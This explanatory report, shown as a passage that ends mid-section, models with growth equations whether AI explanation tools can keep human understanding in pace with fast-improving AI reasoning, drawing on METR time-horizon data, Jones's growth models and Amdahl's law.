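# Can AI explanation tools keep human understanding in step with AI reasoning? Constant-factor and growth-rate models

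## Background: human understanding, AI reasoning and the gap between them

An AI explanation tool is any use of artificial intelligence to help a person understand something, such as a tutor, a proof rewritten for readers, a summary of a long program or a diagram. These tools matter more now that AI systems produce mathematics, software and scientific results faster than people can absorb them. AI also helps people understand those results, but whether this help can keep up is an open question. Explanation tools might multiply what people understand by a fixed factor, or they might make understanding grow at a faster rate for as long as AI keeps improving. Learners' own limits might also restrict how much the tools can help.

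A small example shows why the answer matters. Suppose human understanding, measured on a single scale, starts at 100 points and grows by 10 points a year. A new tool lets people learn ten times faster, so they add 100 points a year. A machine's ability also starts at 100 points but doubles every year.

| Year | People without the tool | People with the tool | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
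| 1 | 110 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 120 | 300 | 400 |
| 5 | 150 | 600 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,100 | 102,400 |

At the end of the first year, people with the tool are level with the machine. By year ten they have 1,100 points, compared with the 200 they would have without the tool, but this is only about a hundredth of the machine's total. They are then six and a half years behind the machine; without the tool they would be nine years behind. A tool that made learning a hundred times faster would keep people ahead for longer, but the machine would still pass them in the sixth year. A tool that made people's understanding double every year would keep them level with the machine indefinitely.

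The example makes two assumptions that favor the machine. It assumes that people without the tool add the same amount every year, although knowledge often helps people gain more knowledge. It also assumes that the tool never improves, although the machine behind it does. Much of the disagreement about explanation tools is about how far these assumptions hold.

The AI reasoning frontier is the hardest reasoning that AI systems can carry out at a given date. The comprehension gap is how far this frontier is ahead of human understanding, expressed as a ratio, a difference or a lag in years. Human understanding needs a more careful definition.

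### What counts as understanding

From here on, human understanding means the stock of results and systems that people can explain, apply to new cases and build on without the AI. A person can know what a theorem states, and know that it is correct because a proof-checking program has gone through every step, without having any idea why it is true. Someone who understands the theorem can explain why it holds, predict what goes wrong if one of its conditions is dropped, and adapt the argument to a related problem.

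Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) make much the same distinction in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. One of their starting points is OpenAI's October 6, 2026 release of a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts with supporting proof files. They argue that understanding is not demonstrated by a correct answer, by confidence, or by the sense that an explanation was clear. The last point is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanation tools by asking users whether they were helpful, since a satisfying explanation can be false.

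According to *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts relate, which would explain why explaining, predicting and coping with new cases go together. On this account, understanding also compresses information, because whatever the model can predict no longer needs to be stored separately. Kepler, for example, reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records to three laws. But records can also be compressed without being understood, as when a stenographer shortens them by copying them out in shorthand and learns nothing more about the planets.

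On the same account, people have to show their understanding to others and pass it on, which pushes it toward a few principles that a teacher can state. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't face that pressure. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to tend toward "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for a person to follow. If they are right, some understanding at the AI frontier may have no short version that a tool could give people.

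A person can understand a result without understanding how an AI system computed it. The stock of understanding belongs to a community, because nobody understands everything. For Zhu and colleagues, a community understands something when its members have complementary knowledge, can find and combine the right expertise and examine disagreements, and can keep doing so as members leave and evidence changes. An archive of verified proofs that nobody can use does not qualify. What counts as adequate understanding also depends on its purpose. A materials scientist and a community representative may each understand a new technology well enough for their own job without being able to do the other's. Measuring understanding on a single scale of points is therefore a simplification, but it is useful for thinking about growth.

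### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period of equal length. That percentage is its growth rate, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time. Savings that earn 7 percent a year double about every ten years, so after thirty years they are about eight times what they were. The amount added each year rises even though the growth rate stays the same.

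Exponential growth can be slow, although "exponential" is often used to mean "fast". In the table, the people with the tool learn quickly, but their growth is not exponential, because the 100 points they add each year are a 100 percent gain in the first year and a 10 percent gain in the tenth.

Modest differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every twelve months becomes four times as large, one that doubles every seven months becomes about eleven times as large, and one that doubles every 3.6 months becomes about a hundred times as large.

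### Level effects and growth effects

Economists have long distinguished changes that make a country richer from changes that make it grow faster. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, Robert Lucas (1988) called the first "level effects" and the second "growth effects".

Saving is the usual example of a level effect. Suppose an economy grows 2 percent a year because its technology improves at that rate. Its people start to save more, and the savings pay for more machines per worker. For a decade or two, output grows faster than 2 percent. But each extra machine adds less than the one before it, and machines wear out, so eventually all the extra savings go toward maintaining the larger stock. Growth returns to 2 percent, and the country remains richer than it would otherwise have been by a fixed percentage, say 10 percent.

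Faster technological progress, by contrast, gives the country a lead that keeps growing. If technology improved by 3 percent a year instead of 2, the country would also be about 10 percent richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. After seventy years it would be nearly twice as rich.

For the first ten years, the two countries could look much the same. This is a serious problem for anyone studying explanation tools. If students with an AI tutor learn twice as much in a one-year trial, the result fits both a one-off gain and a lasting change in the growth rate, and the trial is too short to distinguish them.

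### How fast AI reasoning is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An AI system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, and it cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person two hours.

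METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later revision of the data, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. By May 2026, the best models were exceeding the test's range, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

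On November 20, 2026, METR published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year.

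The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is because an error that multiplies every timing by the same factor changes the level of the trend line but not its slope.

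A doubling of task length may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time applies only to the measure used to calculate it. If AI's time horizon grows tenfold a year, a tool that made people learn ten times faster would offset exactly one year of that growth only if hours of task length and human understanding were on the same scale, and nobody has shown that they are.

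Exam-style benchmarks have a different weakness. They measure the share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right, so scores cannot pass 100 percent, and gains have to shrink near the top even if the models improve as fast as ever. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law, the best score rose from 13.4 percent at the exam's release in early 2025 to 44.7 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 about a year later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

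An index that combines many benchmarks avoids part of this problem. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version of one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This internal version is the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) reports the estimate from the index as 1.9 times and METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

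It seems likely that progress has sped up, but "twice" is a central guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

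This could be either a level effect or a growth effect. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out because they continue along the steeper line. But twelve months is a short period for distinguishing the two effects.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what it would take for the faster rate to last. Progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers, so she estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by perhaps ten times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. On her reasoning, a constant tenfold speed-up of researchers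 would bring a burst of progress and then a return toward the old rate.

These figures all come from work that a computer can score, where AI is strongest. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. AI's abilities are therefore uneven, and the gap between AI reasoning and human understanding is likely to open first in fields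 such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the work.

Human understanding has no measure as good as these. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) compares the amount of text an AI model can take in at once, which doubles about every 14 months, with a shrinking human reading span. However, the human figures rest largely on modeling assumptions.

### Why the gap matters

The gap between human understanding and AI reasoning matters when people are supposed to be in charge of the system. It would be harmless if they needed only the results, since people already rely on many things they do not understand. Directing a system means choosing among the things it could do, and a person who cannot follow the options will tend to approve whatever the system recommends. Checking can be only partly automated, because a program can confirm that software meets its written specification,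 but a person has to judge whether the specification captures what was wanted. An engineer who cannot explain a fault will also struggle to say which change would correct it, or what else that change would break.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people look for signs of understanding when they decide whom to trust, because past performance mostly shows how someone copes with routine conditions. When nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning, people have to judge it mostly by its past performance.

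Zhu and colleagues argue that human understanding would still matter even if AI could find and fix its own errors better than people can. People would still have to decide what they want, weigh trade-offs that affect others and steer the work that comes next. Some would also answer for the consequences, and a person who has responsibility without enough control can end up taking the blame for a system's failures. A partial but accurate understanding can be enough for these tasks, even if no one understands every discovery, provided people also know where they are depending on someone else's expertise.

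## What each model implies for the gap, in equations

Two equations, one for how AI reasoning improves and one for how people learn, are enough to compare the main views of explanation tools. In these equations, the views differ on the values of two exponents and on whether human understanding has a ceiling.

### How the AI frontier grows

Let M stand for the AI reasoning frontier and t for time in years. If AI reasoning grows exponentially, then

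M = M₀ · e^(mt)

Here M₀ is the frontier at the start, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and m is the growth rate per year. M doubles every 0.693/m years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2). If M doubles every six months, m is 1.39 and the frontier quadruples each year. If M doubles every three months, m is 2.77 and the frontier grows sixteenfold each year.

There is reasonable evidence for this shape. METR fitted three curves to the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also decided against an S-shaped curve, because time horizons had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data can greatly change the ceiling that an S-curve predicts. In other fields METR found similar exponential trends but different absolute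 horizons, which suggests that m is similar across fields but M₀ varies.

The value of m depends on the period and the choice of tasks. In a January update with more long tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR's older task set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The examples below use doubling times of six months and three months, which are close to the ends of METR's newer range.

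Assuming a constant m may understate the gap. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before would mean that m has risen. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of that acceleration. The update's forecasters all now expect that in 2027 AI systems will be good enough at research for a company to prefer them to a team of the best human researchers. If they are right, m will probably keep rising.

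The uneven steps that Fithian found in task length occur mostly in tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. For longer tasks, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of length, so treating each further doubling as an equal step looks defensible for today's best models.

### How human understanding grows

Let H stand for human understanding. Its growth follows

dH/dt = k · r · H^φ

The left side, dH/dt, is the speed of learning in points per year. On the right, r covers everything that affects learning apart from the tool and existing knowledge, such as how many people study and for how long. The tool multiplier k is 1 without a tool and 10 with one that makes learning ten times faster.

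The feedback exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing understanding speeds up learning. When φ is 0, H^φ is always 1, so people who understand more learn no faster. When φ is 0.5, people who understand four times as much learn twice as fast. When φ is 1, people who understand twice as much learn twice as fast.

The equation comes from the economics of research. Older models implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this. He proposed a modified model, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, sets out in its simplest form:

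dA/dt = ν · L · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and ν (nu) is a constant for each researcher's productivity. A positive φ means that past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls the "standing on shoulders" effect. Jones compares a negative φ to a fishing pond, where each fish is harder to catch as fewer remain. For learning, φ could also be positive or negative. Someone who knows algebra finds calculus easier, but people also tend to learn the easy parts of a subject first.

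The equation, the exponent 1/(1−φ) used below, and the formula for long-run growth come from Jones's work. The application to explanation tools, the ceiling example, everything about the lag, and all the worked numbers are original to this report.

Understanding differs from ideas in one important way. Once someone has designed a computer chip, any number of factories can use the design, but each team of engineers still has to learn it. Understanding is therefore closer to what economists call human capital, the skills that people carry with them. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, has an equation for that as well:

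dh/dt = u · h^ψ − δ · h

One person's skill is h, and u is the share of time they spend learning. The exponent ψ (psi) has the same role as φ, and δ (delta) is the rate at which skills decay. Apart from the decay, this is the same kind of equation as the one for H, so the main results carry over.

### A tool with a fixed multiplier

The earlier example has 100 points at the start, 10 more in the first year without a tool, and a tool with k = 10 that never improves. What happens next depends on φ.

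With φ = 0, understanding grows in a straight line:

H = H₀ + k · r · t

H₀ is understanding at the start, which is 100 points for everyone. The line is ten times as steep with the tool as without it. The ratio of understanding with the tool to understanding without it therefore starts at one and approaches ten as the initial 100 points become a smaller share of the total.

With φ between 0 and 1, the algebra is easier if one follows H^(1−φ) in place of H. By the chain rule of calculus, its speed of growth is (1−φ) · H^(−φ) · dH/dt. Substituting the learning equation for dH/dt cancels the H terms and leaves (1−φ) · k · r, which is constant. So H^(1−φ) grows in a straight line, and

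H = [H₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ) · k · r · t]^(1/(1−φ))

After a long time, the starting term hardly matters, and understanding with the tool is k^(1/(1−φ)) times what it would have been without it. If φ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a tool that makes learning ten times faster eventually leaves people with a hundred times as much understanding. The gain is much larger than the tool's multiplier because people use what they have learned to learn more, but it is still a constant factor.

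With φ = 1, understanding grows exponentially:

H = H₀ · e^(krt)

The growth rate is k · r, so the tool permanently raises it from 10 percent to 100 percent a year.

This table gives the understanding of people with the tool as a multiple of what they would have had without it.

| Years with the tool | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 16 | 8,100 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 41 | 530 billion |
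| Eventually | 10 | 100 | no limit |

The three columns are close together after one year and have almost nothing in common after thirty.

People who say that a tool "multiplies the rate of learning" and people who say that it "changes the growth rate" can therefore both be right. In every column, the tool makes people learn ten times as many points per year at any given level of understanding. But when φ is below 1, the growth rate eventually falls toward 1/((1−φ)t), which doesn't depend on k. With φ = 0.5, understanding after a hundred years grows 2.0 percent a year with the tool and 1.7 percent without it. The two descriptions conflict only when φ is below 1; at φ = 1, multiplying the speed of learning also multiplies the growth rate.

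Jones found the same pattern in research. If an economy moves a larger share of its people into research, it ends up with more ideas, by a factor that depends on the power 1/(1−φ), but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. Liang (2026) has a related result for work in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Better AI agents reduce the human effort needed per unit of a task, but total effort still rises in proportion to the task's size.

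The division at φ = 1 is sharp in the mathematics but less sharp over a human lifetime. If φ is 0.9, a tenfold tool has only a level effect, but over a very long time it multiplies understanding by ten billion. Against a machine that also starts at 100 points and doubles every year, people with this tool would be ahead for most of the first decade and level with the machine, at 102,400 points, in year ten. They would then fall behind, and by year twenty they would have 5.9 million points to the machine's 105 million. Whether φ is exactly 1 therefore matters less to anyone concerned mainly with the next ten years.

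It would be surprising if φ were exactly 1. Several well-known growth models of the early 1990s, including Paul Romer's, in effect made this assumption for research. Lucas made the same assumption about human skills in 1988, and Jones thinks there is "essentially no evidence" for it. If φ were 1 for human skills, a child whose parents had twice as much human capital as another child's would learn twice as much per hour. Countries that invested more in education would grow permanently faster than others, and growth in the United States would have sped up during the twentieth century as people spent longer in school. Jones points out that neither happened. His evidence is about people learning without AI, so a tool that changed how knowledge builds on itself could in principle change φ, but this would need to be shown.

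Forgetting makes the fixed-multiplier case worse. People forget things, and experts retire and have to be replaced. If a community loses a share δ of its understanding each year and φ is below 1, H eventually stops growing at (kr/δ)^(1/(1−φ)), the level where people lose as much as they learn. With φ = 0 and a loss of 2 percent a year, the people in the example would stop at 500 points without the tool and 5,000 with it.

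### A tool that improves with AI

A fixed multiplier leaves out the possibility that better AI models also explain better. The simplest way to include this is to write

k = M^θ

where θ (theta) is the tool exponent. If θ is 0, the tool never improves. If θ is 1, it improves in proportion to AI reasoning. With θ = 0.3, AI reasoning has to improve tenfold for the tool multiplier to double. A constant in front of M^θ would change the level of understanding without changing its long-run growth, and the worked examples use one so that every tool begins with k = 10.

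Dividing the learning equation by H gives the growth rate of understanding:

growth rate of H = r · M^θ / H^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. The top grows at θm, since M grows at m. If H grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = θm / (1−φ)

The growth of understanding tends toward this rate. If H is growing more slowly, the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom, so H's growth speeds up. If H is growing faster, the reverse happens.

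Jones solves his own equation the same way and gets n/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. An improving tool has the same effect for learners as a growing number of researchers has in his model. A growing number of learners would help here too, but not much. If their number grew by 1 percent a year and φ were 0.5, they would add 2 percentage points to the growth rate of understanding, while AI reasoning with a six-month doubling time grows at 139 percent.

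People keep pace if g is at least m. Dividing both sides by m and rearranging gives the condition, for φ below 1:

θ + φ ≥ 1

The speed of AI progress cancels out because the tool improves faster when AI does. Whether people keep pace in the long run therefore depends only on the two exponents. If the exponents are large enough, this is a strong argument for the optimists.

If θ + φ = 1, AI reasoning and human understanding grow equally fast, and the ratio between them settles at a value that increases with m. When both exponents are 0.5 and the tool starts with a tenfold effect, AI reasoning ends up 1.9 times as high as human understanding if AI doubles every six months, and 7.7 times as high if it doubles every three months.

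If the sum is above 1, people eventually catch up. Under the equation, they would then overtake AI, which makes little sense if they learn only from AI's explanations. After catching up, they would have to make their own discoveries to get ahead.

Below 1, people fall behind even if their understanding is growing quickly. With θ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, human understanding grows at 0.6 times the rate of AI reasoning, so if AI reasoning doubles every six months, human understanding doubles every ten. Over ten years, AI reasoning doubles twenty times and human understanding doubles twelve times, so the ratio of AI reasoning to human understanding becomes 256 times as large.

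The condition is hard to meet if φ is low. For research, Jones reports estimates that work out to a φ of about −2 for the American economy and 0.8 for the density of computer chips. A θ of 0.2 would be enough if human understanding behaved like chip design, but θ would have to be 3 if it behaved like the wider economy. Neither value of φ is an estimate for understanding, and the wide range is a good reason not to assume one.

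The formula for g is undefined at φ = 1 because it divides by zero. With a fixed tool, people keep pace only if k · r is at least m. If the tool improves at all, their growth rate rises without limit, and they eventually catch up with any AI system that grows at a constant rate.

### A ceiling on understanding

So far nothing has limited how much people can understand. Suppose there is a maximum, Hmax, set by memory, attention and the length of a working life. A simple version makes learning slow down as people get closer to it:

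dH/dt = k · r · (1 − H/Hmax)

When H is small, the bracket is close to 1 and people learn at full speed. At the ceiling it is 0, and they stop. The solution is

H = Hmax − (Hmax − H₀) · e^(−krt/Hmax)

The tool multiplier k appears only in the exponent, where it multiplies t, so making k ten times as large has the same effect as letting ten times as many years pass. In the example, the ceiling is 1,000 points with or without the tool. People would need 69 years to cover half the distance to it without the tool and about 7 years with it.

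The tool therefore looks best early on. After ten years, people with it have 669 points and people without it have 186, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio falls to 2.9 after thirty years and 1.5 after a hundred. With φ = 0 and no ceiling, the ratio instead rises toward ten.

An improving tool only brings people to the ceiling sooner. If a tool instead raised the ceiling, the question would be whether Hmax could grow as fast as M. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) combines a ceiling on human skill with a separate limit on the benefit of AI answers, which levels off as people ask for more of them.

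### The lag in years

The ratio M/H is hard to picture, and the difference M − H can be misleading. If AI reasoning is always exactly twice human understanding, the difference grows without end even though people are keeping pace. The comprehension lag L is easier to interpret. It is how long ago the AI frontier stood where human understanding stands today. In symbols, M at time t − L equals H at time t, and solving for L gives

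L = ln(M/H) / m

If H grows at rate g, the lag changes each year by

1 − g/m

Each year, AI reasoning advances by one year of AI progress, while human understanding advances by g/m years' worth. The lag therefore grows by 1 − g/m years per year. It grows by a full year per year if understanding stands still (g = 0) and stays constant if understanding grows as fast as AI reasoning (g = m).

Putting the growth rate for an improving tool into this formula gives 1 − θ/(1−φ). With θ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, the lag grows by 0.4 years per year, whether AI doubles every six months or every three months.

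By the same formula, a tool can raise the growth rate of understanding without closing the gap. The fixed tool with φ = 1, for example, raises that rate tenfold, from 10 percent to 100 percent a year. If AI doubles every six months, the lag still grows by 0.28 years a year, compared with 0.93 without the tool. If AI doubles every three months, the lag grows by 0.64 years a year even with the tool. To hold the lag steady, the tool would have to make learning about 14 times faster in the first case and 28 times faster in the second.

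A level effect reduces the lag once. If a tool multiplies H by k, the lag falls by

ln(k) / m

This is the time that AI takes to improve by a factor of k. A tenfold improvement takes 3.3 doublings, so a tenfold gain in understanding removes about 20 months of lag if AI doubles every six months, and about 10 months if it doubles every three. With METR's measured doubling times, the same gain removes 21 months of lag at the rate since 2019, 14 months at the rate since 2023, and just under 10 months at the rate since 2024. METR's uncertainty range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so the reduction at that rate could be anywhere from 12 to 18 months.

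The lag a tool removes grows only with the logarithm of the gain it provides, which makes it hard to solve the problem with one very good tool. At a six-month doubling time, a hundredfold gain removes about 40 months of lag and a thousandfold gain removes 60. Each further tenfold gain removes another 20 months, however hard it is to achieve.

Most tools also take time to deliver their full gain, because they speed up learning rather than add directly to the stock of understanding. In the example with φ = 0, a tenfold tool has multiplied understanding by only 5.5 after ten years. At a six-month doubling time, the lag is then about 15 months shorter than it would have been without the tool, and it will eventually shrink by another 5 months.

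The lag is easier to measure than the ratio in one respect, because it depends only on the order of levels. If researchers replaced every score, for people and AI alike, with its square root, a fourfold lead would become a twofold lead, and φ and θ could change too. But AI would still have reached today's human level on the same date, so a three-year lag would still be three years.

Errors in the AI measurements still matter. A systematic error in the human timings by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would shift the lag by 1.2 doublings, or about seven months if AI doubles every six months, but it wouldn't affect whether the lag was growing. An error in the doubling time would be more serious because it would change every conversion from points to years. METR may have had stronger people timing the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler identifies as a possible source of such an error but could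 not test.

The lag also responds late to a change in the speed of AI progress. When m varies, the formula uses the growth rate AI had when it was at people's current level. If AI reasoning starts to improve twice as fast in 2026, the ratio between AI and people starts growing faster immediately, but the lag doesn't respond until people reach AI's 2026 level, which could be years later. From then on, each year of human progress covers half as many years of AI progress as before.

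### The models side by side

The table below compares the models. In the last column, people and AI both start at 100 points, AI doubles every six months, every tool starts with a tenfold effect, and people without a tool would add about 10 points in the first year. Any ceiling is 1,000 points.

| Model | Ratio of AI reasoning to human understanding in the long run | Long-run change in the lag, in years per year | Lag after ten years |
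|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, φ = 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 1 | 9.5 years |
| Fixed tool, φ = 0 | Grows without limit, but is eventually 10 times smaller than without the tool | Approaches 1 | 8.3 years |
| Fixed tool, φ = 0.5 | Grows without limit, but is eventually 100 times smaller than without the tool | Approaches 1 | 7.4 years |
| Fixed tool, φ = 1 | Grows if kr is below m, shrinks if kr is above m | 1 − kr/m, here 0.28 | 2.8 years |
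| Improving tool, θ + φ below 1 (θ = 0.3, φ = 0.5) | Grows without limit | 1 − θ/(1−φ), here 0.4 | 3.7 years |
| Improving tool, θ + φ = 1 (θ = 0.5, φ = 0.5) | Constant, here 1.9 | 0 | 0.5 years |
| Improving tool, θ + φ above 1 (θ = 0.7, φ = 0.5) | Shrinks until people catch up | Negative until people catch up | None; people catch up in about two years |
| Ceiling, fixed tool | Grows without limit, and the tool eventually makes no difference | Approaches 1 | 8.6 years |

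## The case that AI tools give only a constant-factor gain

The amount a person learns in a year is the hours they spend learning multiplied by how much they learn per hour. People who expect only a constant-factor gain accept that AI tools can raise the amount learned per hour a great deal, because much study time goes on looking for the right source, decoding unfamiliar notation or being stuck on a step that a good tutor could explain in a minute. But once a tool removes this waste, the learner still has to think the idea through, and the tool doesn't make anyone think faster. Study hours are also limited. Someone who studies for two hours a day could study for sixteen at most, which is an eightfold gain that can happen only once.

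In the equations above, this means the tool multiplier k may become large but eventually stops rising, and the feedback exponent φ is below 1. A tenfold gain in understanding then shortens the lag once, by 10 to 20 months at the doubling times used earlier, after which the lag keeps growing.

Whether this is right depends on how firm the limits on human thought are and whether people have to give some thought to every part of what they understand.

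### How fast people think

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Its simplest example is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply on random letters, which suggests that finger speed is not the main limit.

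Across the activities that Zheng and Meister collected, people take in roughly 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading near the top at 28 to 45. In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, contestants inspect the cube first and then solve it without looking. One record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. Memory champions manage about 5 bits per second with strings of binary digits and 18 with a shuffled deck of cards. The senses, by comparison, gather about a billion bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for a hundred years would take in less than four gigabytes.

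People also think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although a player who could follow many lines at once would have a huge advantage. An AI tutor could write a thousand explanations in parallel, but the student would have to read them one by one.

A faster connection to the brain might not help much. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a brain implant would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and could just as well use a telephone. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. Implants could reduce errors and shorten the path from intention to action, and it is still an open question whether the brain contains a faster stream of thought that speech and movement slow down. But Jiang warns that a better interface may not help people form new thoughts any faster.

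Researchers disagree about what the estimate should count. According to Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit does not hold for the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of the information that passes through a person. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The objection matters little for explanation tools, because understanding a result well enough to explain it is mostly a conscious task.

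The measured rate also depends on the unit. Speech carries about 39 bits per second counting sounds but only about 13 counting words, according to figures collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). This doesn't undermine the constant-factor case, which requires the rate to be fixed but not to be exactly 10 bits per second.

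A harder problem is that the rate counts choices but ignores how much each choice conveys. Jiang points out that a few words can call up a large body of shared knowledge. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that speaker and listener both hold. "Fourier transform" takes about a second to say, but an engineer gets far more from it than a child does. As people's codebooks grow, the same few bits can convey more and more. The limit still applies to learning new entries, but old entries help to explain new ones. Zheng and Meister's estimate therefore supports the claim that thinking has a fixed speed, but it is compatible with any value of φ and cannot show that the gain from a tool is a fixed factor.

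### Amdahl's law

The idea that the slowest part of a process limits the whole has a standard formula in computing. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If an improvement makes one part of a job s times faster, and that part used to take a share f of the total time, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about AI in chip design, writing a design takes 20 percent of an engineer's time and AI does it 20 times faster. A 100-hour job then takes 81 hours, a speed-up of only 1.235, because the writing shrinks from 20 hours to one and the other 80 hours stay the same. Even if the writing took no time, the job would take 80 hours, a speed-up of 1.25.

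If f is the share of study time that a tool could remove, then even the best tool can speed up learning by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f). The tenfold tool in the earlier examples therefore requires f to be at least 90 percent, and a hundredfold tool would require at least 99 percent. Those shares are high, given that a single proof can take an afternoon of thought.

Real work doesn't always fit the formula. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that stages can overlap, and that a faster tool may save no time if its output would have to wait for review anyway. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents and found that their speedups fell short of Amdahl's limit even on work that was easy to divide.

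The formula also assumes that the job stays the same. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with a faster tool often take on more work. A student whose AI tutor is excellent at routine material might learn ten times as much of it. Measured by volume, that gain would exceed the limit that Amdahl's law sets for the original syllabus, but the student would have skipped the hard ideas.

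### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang applies Amdahl's reasoning to people who direct AI agents. In this model, a task consists of E decisions. A share ν of them (unrelated to the ν in Jones's equation) is novel, meaning the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants.

Human effort has four components. Specification is telling the agent what to do, and it grows with the number of novel decisions, ν · E. Verification is checking the output. A bigger task produces more output, and the person has to look at some minimum share of it. Correction is fixing errors, which Liang treats as a random walk: small mistakes accumulate, and the work drifts away from what the person intended. To keep the drift within a given tolerance, the person has to step in at regular intervals, so a task that is twice as long needs twice as many interventions. Decomposition is dividing the task into pieces that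 an agent can handle, and Liang assumes that it grows in proportion too. Adding the four gives

human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

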